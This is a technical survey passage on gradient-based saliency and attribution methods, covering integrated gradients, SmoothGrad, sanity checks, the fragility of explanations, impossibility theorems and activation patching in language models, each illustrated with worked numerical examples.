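Multiplying by the input doesn't help where the gradient is zero. For example, a ReLU network can compute y = min(1, a) as 1 − ReLU(1 − a). This function is flat above a = 1, so at a = 2 the gradient is 0 and the score is 2 × 0 = 0. But setting a to zero lowers y from 1 to 0, so the ablation effect is 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses this function to show that gradients fail a minimal requirement that an input should not score zero if changing it alone changes the output.

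The function y = min(1, a + b) is flat at a = b = 1, as in the earlier example of two attention heads with a capped sum, so both scores are 0. This time the single ablation effects are also 0, because either input alone keeps y at 1. Removing both lowers y to 0.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses an example of the second kind and also calls it saturation. It is better to treat the two cases separately, because they have different causes. With one input, the gradient gives a wrong estimate of the ablation effect, and a better estimate would fix the problem. With two inputs, the estimate is exactly right, but the inputs are redundant. Either one alone is enough to keep y the same, so no experiment that removes one at a time can detect that y depends on them. Removing pairs would detect it, but an image of 224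 × 224 pixels has more than a billion pairs.

Neighbouring pixels in an image carry much the same information. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and measured the change in the output, the map was concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

The gradient can also make a score far too large. In another example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the output is ReLU(a − 10). At a = 9.99 the score is 0. At a = 10.01 the gradient is 1 and the score jumps to 10.01, although removing a lowers the output by only 0.01.

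### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, replaces the local slope of each nonlinear function with its average slope between its reference input and its actual input. It first runs the network on a reference image, such as a black one, and stores every activation. It then runs an ordinary backward pass, except that at each ReLU it uses the change in the ReLU's output from the reference divided by the change in its input.

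In 1 − ReLU(1 − a), raising a from 0 to 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of output change to input change is 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the score for a is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If a is replaced by the sum of two inputs that each rise from 0 to 1, the ReLU's input changes by the same amount and each input's score is 0.5. For ReLU(a − 10), the score at a = 10.01 is 0.01, so it doesn't jump as a passes 10.

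Shrikumar and colleagues tested the 2016 version on artificial DNA sequences, so they knew which patterns mattered. A sequence belonged to the positive class only if it contained both GATA and CAGATG. In the example they show, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA.

DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but its scores depend on how a network computes its function. For instance, ReLU(a − 1 − b) and ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − b) are equal whenever a and b are not negative. At a = 3 and b = 1, with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives a and b scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first form, and 2 and −1 in the second. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* objects to this because two networks with identical behaviour should get identical explanations. Ancona and colleagues also found that the basic version of DeepLIFT fails in recurrent networks that multiply activations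 together.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the first problem by using only true gradients of the whole function. It collects them along the straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient as α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). For y = min(1, a) at a = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For y = min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1, both inputs rise together and their sum reaches 1 halfway, so each has an average gradient of 0.5 and a score of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

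The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is the completeness property. As α increases, F changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of each input's gradient times its difference from the baseline. The integral of that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 is both the total change in F and the sum of the scores.

Integrated gradients therefore equals the ablation effect for a single input, but the two generally differ for several inputs, because integrated gradients changes all of them together while ablation changes one. The table compares the methods on small examples, using a baseline of zero and listing the scores of a and b in that order.

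| Function | Input | Gradient times activation | Single ablation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a) | a = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(a − 10) | a = 10.01 | 10.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| min(1, a + b) | a = b = 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3a + ab | a = 2, b = 1 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 | 7, 1 |
| min(a, b) | a = 1, b = 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In 3a + ab, integrated gradients splits the shared term ab, worth 2, equally between a and b. The scores then add up to 8, but they no longer match the ablation effects, as the plain score does. The error is worse in the last row, where removing b lowers min(a, b) from 1 to 0, yet b scores zero because a is the smaller of the two all along the path. The Shapley value from game theory, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be added, would give each 0.5. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice between these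 answers "somewhat subjective", but both are wrong as estimates of the effect of removing a single input.

Ancona and colleagues showed the difference in a real network by deleting pixels from an image of a handwritten zero one after another, starting with those each method ranked highest. Ranking by single ablation changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions, ranking by integrated gradients had the larger effect. The better method therefore depends on whether one wants to measure the effect of single pixels or of many together.

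In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points, each of which needs a backward pass. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5 percent of the true difference, and it uses 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Sarpong and Commey note that the method reduces to gradient times input when the baseline is zero and the only point is the input. In the example y = min(1, a) at a = 2, one point gives 0 and five points give 0.8. Even 300 backward passes are far fewer than the 50,176 forward passes needed to ablate each pixel of a 224 × 224 image.

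The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline in that example is 1.5 instead of 0, the whole path lies in the flat region, so the score for a is 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. An output near zero is not enough, because tiny, carefully chosen changes to an ordinary photograph can also produce one, and the scores would then partly describe those changes. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues use several shuffled copies of each sequence as baselines and average the results.

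*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends the straight path by arguing that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Others later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of requirements, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. Such theorems establish which properties the scores have, but not that the scores match the effect of a given intervention, as min(a, b) shows.

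### Why the maps are noisy

Gradient maps of photographs also look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Saturation can explain why important pixels are dark, but it does not explain this speckle. Multiplying the gradient by the input or averaging it along a path does not solve the problem. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tested often got the sign of a contribution wrong.

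Smilkov and colleagues say the network may really rely on scattered pixels, which would make the speckles accurate, but they favour another explanation. A ReLU network is linear within each of a vast number of small regions, and its gradient jumps at the borders between them. They gradually added a small random perturbation to an image. The first and last versions looked the same to a person, and the network classified every version correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel still fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest gradient in the image.

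Depth could make such fluctuations worse. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how similar a network's gradients are at two inputs. A gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network on which every neuron is active. In their model, half the neurons in each layer are active for one input, and half of those are also active for the other, so after L layers the two gradients have a correlation of 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections combined with batch normalisation slow the decline to roughly 1/√L, or 0.1 for a hundred layers.

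Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to explain why deep networks are hard to train, and their proof covers untrained networks with random weights. They expect shattering to decrease as training proceeds. Two nearly identical images also probably share more than a quarter of their active neurons, which would make their gradients more alike than the formula predicts. Later work on saliency, such as *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026), nonetheless cites shattering as an established cause of unstable maps.

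In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained that people were building new methods on explanations of the noise that nobody had properly tested. They proposed that the noise appears because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. If a patch of background produces a positive value at some neuron in every layer, a path stays open from that patch to the output, and the patch's pixels get a non-zero gradient.

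To test whether maps highlight irrelevant pixels, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. A network trained on these images had about the same accuracy as before. The patch contained no information about the class, but the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all gave it non-trivial scores. Only DeepLIFT and their own method, RectGrad, gave it low scores.

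The experiment is evidence against the idea that all the speckles mark useful pixels, though Kim and colleagues warn that it does not prove that all noise comes from irrelevant features. Kinks are also unlikely to be the full explanation, since SmoothGrad averages over them and still gave the patch a substantial score.

But a pixel can be useless for the task and still affect the output. Kim and colleagues used the same patch in every training image when they compared the methods. Because those pixels never varied, training did not penalize the network for responding to changes in them. A non-zero gradient there may correctly indicate that changing the patch would alter the output, even if a person would call the patch irrelevant. Testing this would require changing the patch and measuring the effect on the trained network's output.

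In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues tested which activations the network uses. They took 100 correctly classified images and switched off hidden activations in random order, either those on the object or those on the background. Switching off object activations reduced the correct class's lead over the next-highest class more than switching off background activations did. The hidden layers were still active in both areas, though Kim and colleagues judged this by looking at the feature maps and did not count activations.

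RectGrad uses the gradient-times-activation score as a filter. During the backward pass, it lets the gradient through a ReLU only if the score there exceeds a threshold, such as the 98th percentile for that layer. This stops small irrelevant gradients from building up on the way to the pixels, but the final pixel values no longer estimate the effect of removing anything.

### What SmoothGrad repairs

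SmoothGrad treats the fluctuations directly. It adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map M, repeats this n times and averages the maps:

smoothed map = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range worked well, and saw little change beyond 50 samples, which take 50 backward passes per image. They judged the maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images because they had no correct answers to compare them with. Ancona and colleagues warn that such judgements favour maps that match what people expect over maps that reflect what the network does.

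Sarpong and Commey explain that the signed average estimates the gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over noisy copies of the input. The averaging smooths the kinks, but it fixes saturation only when the noise reaches beyond the flat region. For y = min(1, a) at a = 1.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 pushes about 31 percent of the samples below 1, so the average gradient is about 0.31 instead of 0. At a = 2, almost no samples fall below 1, and the average gradient stays at about 0. Redundant inputs deep in a flat region likewise keep scores of about 0.

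Smilkov and colleagues report that smoothing integrated gradients in the same way produces cleaner maps. With 50 noisy copies and 20 points per path, this takes 1,000 backward passes.

The noise that SmoothGrad adds can also cause errors by pushing some pixels outside the valid range for an image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds these errors in almost every SmoothGrad map and puts their share at up to 12.6 percent.

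More smoothing also makes the explanation less faithful to the network that made the decision. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) analyses this as a trade-off between stability (networks trained on different halves of the data give similar maps) and fidelity to the unsmoothed map. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) similarly finds that replacing a network with a smoother substitute gives simpler maps that are less faithful to the original. A clean SmoothGrad map may therefore be a good explanation of a smoothed version of the network rather than of the network itself.

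Another option is to compute the score at hidden layers instead of at the pixels and sum it over all the feature maps at each position. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) used such maps to locate objects. For several saliency methods, a weighted average of the maps from all layers located objects better than the map from the best single layer.

### Current vision models

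Both problems persist. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which traces a prediction back to pixels in the training images, describes its unsmoothed maps as "often dominated by noise." It applies SmoothGrad with about 50 samples, the number Smilkov and colleagues settled on in 2017.

How noisy a gradient map is depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares versions of the image classifier ResNet-50. Ordinary training gives noisy gradient maps, while adversarial training, which teaches the network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, gives sparse ones. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε can raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. Training against such attacks therefore penalises that sum, and such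 penalties tend to push many values close to zero.

This suggests that much of the noise comes from ordinary networks themselves, which respond slightly to almost everything, rather than from how gradients measure them. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with feature-map smoothing to get clearer explanations. Such methods replace the network with one that is easier to explain, so they don't help explain a network already in use.

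Saturation can make integrated gradients fail too. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) compared attribution methods on ResNet-50 and on Swin-T, a transformer for images. On Swin-T, integrated gradients performed about as well as plain gradient times input. The paper attributes this to the output being flat along most of the path from the baseline to the input. For example, if y = min(1, a) and a goes from a baseline of 0 to 100, then 50 evenly spaced points fall at 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 100. The function is flat at all of them, so the estimate is 0, the same as gradient times input, while the true effect is 1. Checking whether the scores add up to the change in the output would reveal this error. The similar performance on Swin-T is consistent with the paper's explanation but does not prove it, since two methods can perform equally well for different reasons.

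Transformers add a complication because an attention layer computes weighted averages of its inputs, with weights that also depend on the inputs. The gradient therefore mixes an input's effect through the current weights with its effect on the weights. *DAVE* (2026) separates the two in vision transformers, discards the second and averages the first over altered copies of the image. In the simplest case, y = w · x with a weight w that equals x, the output at x = 3 is 9. The full gradient is 6, which gives a score of 18. The first part alone is 3, which gives a score of 9, the true ablation effect. But if a separate input b sets the weight, so that y = b · x, discarding the second part gives b a score of zero even though removing b would eliminate the output. Similarly, a part of an image that matters only by directing attention elsewhere could disappear from the map.

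## Tests that saliency maps failed

At first, researchers mostly judged saliency maps by looking at them. From 2017 on, they also changed the input encoding, the network's weights, the image or the training data, and checked whether the map responded as a good explanation should. The table gives the results for three methods.

| What the test changes | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
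|---|---|---|---|
| A constant shifts the inputs and a bias cancels the shift | same map | different map | depends on the baseline |
| Random weights replace the learned ones | map changes | signs change, outline of the image stays | signs change, outline of the image stays |
| The image changes imperceptibly | map can change completely | map can change completely | map can change completely, but less easily |
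| The highest-scoring pixels disappear and a new network trains without them | worse than random choice | not tested | worse than random choice |

### Shifting the input

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) changed how a network's input is encoded without changing what the network computes. If an input reaches a first-layer neuron through a weight w, adding a constant m to the input adds w · m to the neuron's total. Subtracting w · m from the neuron's bias cancels the addition, so every later activation, the output and the gradient stay the same.

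For example, a neuron with a weight of 2 and no bias receives an input of 1 and outputs 2. Its gradient is 2, so the gradient-times-input score is 2 × 1 = 2. If the input shifts by 3, to 4, and the bias drops to −6, the output is still 2 × 4 − 6 = 2 and the gradient is still 2, but the score is 2 × 4 = 8.

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built the equivalent network for values from −1 to 0. Both networks were 98.3 percent accurate. Their gradient maps were identical, but their gradient-times-input maps differed. In the first encoding, black is zero, so only the strokes can get a score. In the second, pure white is zero, so the background gets scores and the brightest parts of the strokes get none.

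Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline, which moved from 0 to −1 along with the data, and failed with a baseline fixed at zero. SmoothGrad did not help, because it only averages the underlying method's scores.

The shift can even produce a chosen map. To give a pixel the score s, the shift must move the pixel's value to s divided by its gradient. Kindermans and colleagues computed such a shift from a drawing of a cat and limited it to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The gradient-times-input map of the digit then showed a cat, as did the integrated-gradients maps with either baseline.

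If the score is meant to estimate an ablation effect, the higher score in the example is correct, though they treat the change as a failure of the methods. Setting the shifted input to zero lowers the output from 2 to −6, an effect of exactly 8. In the original encoding, this is the same as setting the input to −3. The shift changed what zero stands for, so measured ablation would fail the test in the same way.

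Sarpong and Commey similarly say that sensitivity to the baseline comes from a choice that users rarely see, and they propose that studies report the choice. If the baseline shifts together with the input, the score stays the same. In the example, the baseline moves from 0 to 3, and the score is still (4 − 3) × 2 = 2. Shifting the baseline would also work for the cat, where the black baseline failed because a uniform image cannot match a shift that differs from pixel to pixel.

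The test does expose a practical danger, because many image pipelines subtract the average colour from every pixel. Zero then no longer means black, and a reader who does not know this will misread the map. Kindermans and colleagues add that anyone would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but a similar distortion in a language or audio model could go unnoticed.

They tested only inputs, but the same construction works for hidden units. Adding a constant c to a unit's activation and correcting the next layer's biases doesn't change the network's output, but it changes the unit's score by c times its gradient. Zero is the right baseline for pruning, because a deleted unit contributes zero, but it is less suitable for finding out what a unit does. If an attention head's output always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, the head acts mostly as a fixed bias. Its score can be large, even though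 replacing its output with a constant 5 would change almost nothing.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when those weights are replaced. The paper tested Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

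Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map in the last convolutional layer by that map's average gradient, adds up the results and keeps the positive part, so it is close to a gradient-times-activation score at a hidden layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave nearly the same maps with all weights random as with trained weights.

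For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers. When they ignored the scores' signs, however, the maps remained similar, and the shape of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can copy edges from the photograph into the map, as Smilkov and colleagues had pointed out. Even if a random network's gradient has nothing to do with the image, the product still tends to be large where pixel values are large, though its signs are random. On MNIST, the black background scores zero in every network, so the digit stands out. Displaying absolute values hides the random signs, so viewers can mistake the outline of the image for an explanation of the network's output.

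Gradients alone can also show outlines that the network never learned. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter and a ReLU, then sums the outputs. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. Within a uniform area they are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

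A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95 percent of those labels. Accuracy on new images stayed at chance. Compared with maps from a network trained on the correct labels, the gradient maps changed substantially, but the gradient-times-input maps changed mainly in their signs and still clearly showed the digit.

A method that returned fresh random noise every time would pass these tests, so passing proves little. A failure is more informative, but the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) redesigned the weight test with images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object in trained networks, and both passed. Guided backpropagation may therefore have failed the original test partly because most of those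 images had a single main object, which it would outline whether the network was trained or random.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified, including DeepLIFT, produced different maps when the network's weights were randomized. It also suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, some of the drop in correlation between the original and randomized maps comes from this added noise rather than from losing what the network had learned.

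Srinivas and Fleuret propose the stricter requirement that a map should change whenever a change in the parameters alters the output. In the network w₁ · ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁, changing b₁ changes the output but not the gradient, so gradient methods, including gradient times input, fail this test. But changing b₁ does not change the effect of ablating x, because b₁ adds the same amount to the output with or without x, so a score that estimates ablation should not depend on b₁.

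Weight randomisation is still a common check on new methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) both randomised their networks layer by layer and reported that their maps changed.

### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small changes to an image that alter the map but not the predicted class. They tested gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, but not gradient times input, on 512 photographs that the image classifier SqueezeNet had classified correctly. Random changes already had a large effect. They moved every pixel value up or down by 8, on what is normally a scale from 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. (In an image of about 50,000 pixels, two unrelated maps would share about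 2 percent.)

Deliberate changes disrupted the maps much more. In one attack, Ghorbani and colleagues altered the image in 300 small steps, each chosen to lower the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest. In another, they moved the focus of the map from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

They attribute this to the network's curvature. A small change δ to the image changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Having many inputs makes this worse, because many tiny changes add up. Suppose the output is g(w · x), a curved function of one weighted sum. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes w · x by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, that sum is 10 for 100 inputs and 100 for 10,000 inputs.

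This example explains only part of the effect. Its gradient is always w times a single number, so changing the image scales every pixel's gradient by the same factor without changing their ranking. For the ranking to change, a network needs several hidden units that respond differently. The example also doesn't explain how the map can change while the prediction stays the same, because the direction of image change that most affects the map also most affects the prediction. In deeper networks these can be two different directions, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that they can be perpendicular.

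Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can alter an image to produce a saliency map of their choice. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog until its map matched that of a cat. They used gradient descent to reduce both the difference between the two maps and the change in the network's output. Changing a map this way requires a nonzero second derivative, but a ReLU's is zero, so they searched on a copy of the network that used softplus, a smooth substitute, and then checked the altered image on the original network. The attack worked for all six methods they tested, including gradient times input, on 100 images each. No predicted class changed, and the typical change in the output was about 0.001.

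Dombrowski and colleagues also derive a limit on such attacks. All the images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface keeps the output constant, but the gradient turns as the surface bends. If the curvature is nowhere greater than λ, moving a distance d changes the gradient, scaled to length 1, by at most λd. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so there is no limit. Softplus rounds off the kinks:

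softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

The curvature is then at most β times a constant that depends on the weights, so a smaller β lowers this limit. The proof covers only the direction of the plain gradient. But an imperceptible change to the image hardly alters the pixel values, so any large change it causes in gradient times input must come almost entirely from the gradient.

Their remedy is to compute the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus with β near 1, while the original network still makes the predictions. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images. It takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 of each for a similar effect. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, but with less success. As with SmoothGrad, the map explains a smoother network than the one that made the decision. *Certifiably Robust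 Interpretation in Deep Learning*, a 2019 paper, instead trains the network on MNIST images altered to distort its maps. This made the maps more robust, and clearer on unaltered images.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient may be correct for both images, and that the network itself may respond differently to each. Testing whether the pixels' contributions also differ would require ablating the same pixels in both images and comparing the effects.

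The owner of a model can manipulate its maps too. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a model's behaviour on realistic inputs does not determine many of its gradients. If two inputs are equal in all real data, for example, the functions x₁ + x₂ and 101x₁ − 99x₂ give the same output on that data. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the gradient-times-input scores are 1 and 1 for the first function, and 101 and −99 for the second. Measured ablation gives the same scores, and it also relies on unrealistic inputs because it sets only one of the two to zero. A more accurate estimate of the ablation effect would therefore not solve this problem.

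### Removing pixels and retraining

A direct way to test a saliency map is to delete the pixels it scores highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall simply because images with deleted pixels look unlike the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and test images. After each deletion, they trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch and repeated the training five times. If a map is good, accuracy should still fall substantially after retraining.

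When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of pixels in ImageNet images, accuracy fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent without retraining, but only to 63.5 percent with it. In an artificial task where 4 of 16 inputs were useful, deleting inputs according to the worst possible ranking quickly reduced accuracy without retraining, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

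On three sets of photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients did less damage than removing random pixels, at every level from 10 to 90 percent. A simple edge detector did as well as these methods or better. Applying SmoothGrad to gradients or integrated gradients made the results worse. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random.

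Part of the failure probably comes from how the test ranks pixels. Squaring the scores of a single map, without averaging, lifted all three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so the original scores must have included negative ones, and the test ranked the most strongly negative pixels last. Pruning had a similar problem with signed scores. But the ranking problem doesn't explain most of the advantage of the two better variants, which Hooker and colleagues leave as an open question.

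The main objection is that the retrained network differs from the original. Suppose two pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A correct map scores the second pixel zero. A new network trained without the first pixel learns to use the second, so accuracy stays the same and the correct map looks worthless. Srinivas and Fleuret raise this objection. Hooker and colleagues accept that redundant inputs can make a good map look bad, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative.

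The test also favours maps that highlight solid areas, because a new network can often fill in scattered gaps from redundant neighbouring pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10 and found that its own method scored slightly below two others with smoother maps. When its maps were smoothed too, it scored about the same.

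One possible reason gradients did worse than random choice is that the positions of their gaps depend on the image. If the removed pixels lie along the edges of an object, the new network can learn the object's shape from the pattern of grey pixels. The scattering of the gaps cannot explain the result, because random choice scatters gaps too.

The test therefore measures how much a new network can learn without certain pixels, while gradient times input estimates what the existing network would lose without them. A poor result does not show that the estimate is wrong, and Hooker and colleagues did not test gradient times input itself.

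### What the proofs rule out

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can have both of two desirable properties, weak dependence and a broad form of completeness. Weak dependence applies to networks that are linear within separate regions, such as ReLU networks. It requires the map within each region to depend only on that region's weights and bias, not on the exact input. Completeness requires that the output can be computed from the map and the input.

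With a single input x, the network computes wx + b within a region. Finding the output for every x requires both w and b, but the map has only one number, which cannot normally encode both. With D inputs, the map has D numbers and the linear function has D + 1 parameters.

The gradient is w everywhere in the region, so it has the first property but leaves out b. Integrated gradients has only the second property. In one example, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are greater than 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The higher score moves from x₂ to x₁, although the output is 3x₁ + x₂ at both points.

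Gradient times input has neither property when the network has biases, because wx varies with x and leaves out b. The proof doesn't apply to networks without biases, because their plain gradient is constant within each region and multiplying it by the input recovers the whole output. Srinivas and Fleuret solve the problem for networks with biases by scoring the biases as well.

Their proof also connects two earlier complaints. Critics of gradients pointed to saturation, where the map does not account for the output. Kindermans and colleagues criticised methods whose maps change with the encoding while the network's sensitivity stays the same. Resolving either complaint requires something close to one of the two properties, and a method that fixes one problem tends to reintroduce the other.

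In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an input's score can show how the output responds to small changes in that input. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete, in the usual, narrower sense, and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, it scores each input using only that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

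The proof makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must extend beyond the small neighbourhood of the input under study. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise-linear functions outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. Under these assumptions, for any score and any local behaviour, some model has both, so the score cannot be used to tell whether a model's output rises or falls at the input. In the worst case, using the score is no better than guessing.

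For example, two functions of a single input x can both go from 0 at the baseline, x = 0, to 1 at x = 1. The first rises in a straight line, so its slope at x = 1 is 1. The second rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls in a straight line to 1, so its slope at x = 1 is −1. A complete method gives the input x = 1 a score of 1 for both functions, even though their slopes there have opposite signs.

But 1 is also the correct ablation effect in both cases. The theorem shows that such scores do not measure the effects of small changes, but it does not show that they fail to measure the effect of removal. Gradient times input gives scores of 1 and −1, which correctly distinguish the slopes but have the wrong sign for the second ablation effect.

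The theorem does not cover gradient times input, because the method is not complete for ordinary networks with biases. It is complete for ReLU networks without biases, but those networks are too restricted to satisfy the second assumption. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always succeeds if the changes are small enough. Gradient times input also succeeds in that case wherever the input is not zero, since dividing by the input recovers the gradient. Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

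To test whether trained networks behave as badly as the worst-case proof allows, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single inputs by up to 10 percent of their range. They checked whether each method could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on simple tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, including gradients, probably because the changes were too large for a local slope to predict their effect.

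They recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead. For ten inputs and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with no false alarms, over 90 percent of cases in which a 5 percent change to the inputs moves the output by more than 1 percent. Methods that learn importance from measured interventions are meant to need fewer runs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of all of them can be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models. If two inputs are nearly identical, one training run may rely on the first and another on the second, so any fixed order is wrong for one of the two resulting networks. This applies to rankings by gradient times input and by measured ablation.

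## Attribution patching in language models

The choice of baseline matters as much inside a language model as it does for saliency maps. To measure what a unit contributes to a task, researchers often use its value on a slightly different prompt as the baseline instead of zero. Activation patching substitutes that value and reruns the model, while attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of the substitution.

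### Activation patching on one task

Indirect object identification is a standard test task in which a model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Jessica". The contrasting prompt replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley". Either Michael or Jessica could now receive the drink, so the model has less reason to choose Jessica.

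The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores its activations. In a third run, on the original prompt, the researcher replaces the value of one unit, such as the output of one attention head at the last word, with its stored value from the contrasting prompt. The later layers then compute with the new value, and the resulting change in the output is the unit's effect. Kramár and colleagues measure the change in the negative log probability of "Jessica". Other studies use the difference between the logits of the two names. If patching a head makes "Jessica" much less likely, the head probably passes on information about which name the sentence repeats.

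In these models, the computation at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. Units before the changed word therefore have the same activations in both runs, so patching them has no effect. Setting them to zero could ruin the output but would reveal little about how the model picks the name.

Activation patching measures how much of the effect of changing the prompt passes through the patched unit. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that replacing the model's whole state after one layer, at every position, has the same effect as changing the prompt, because the later layers take no other input. Replacing the state at a single position usually has a different effect.

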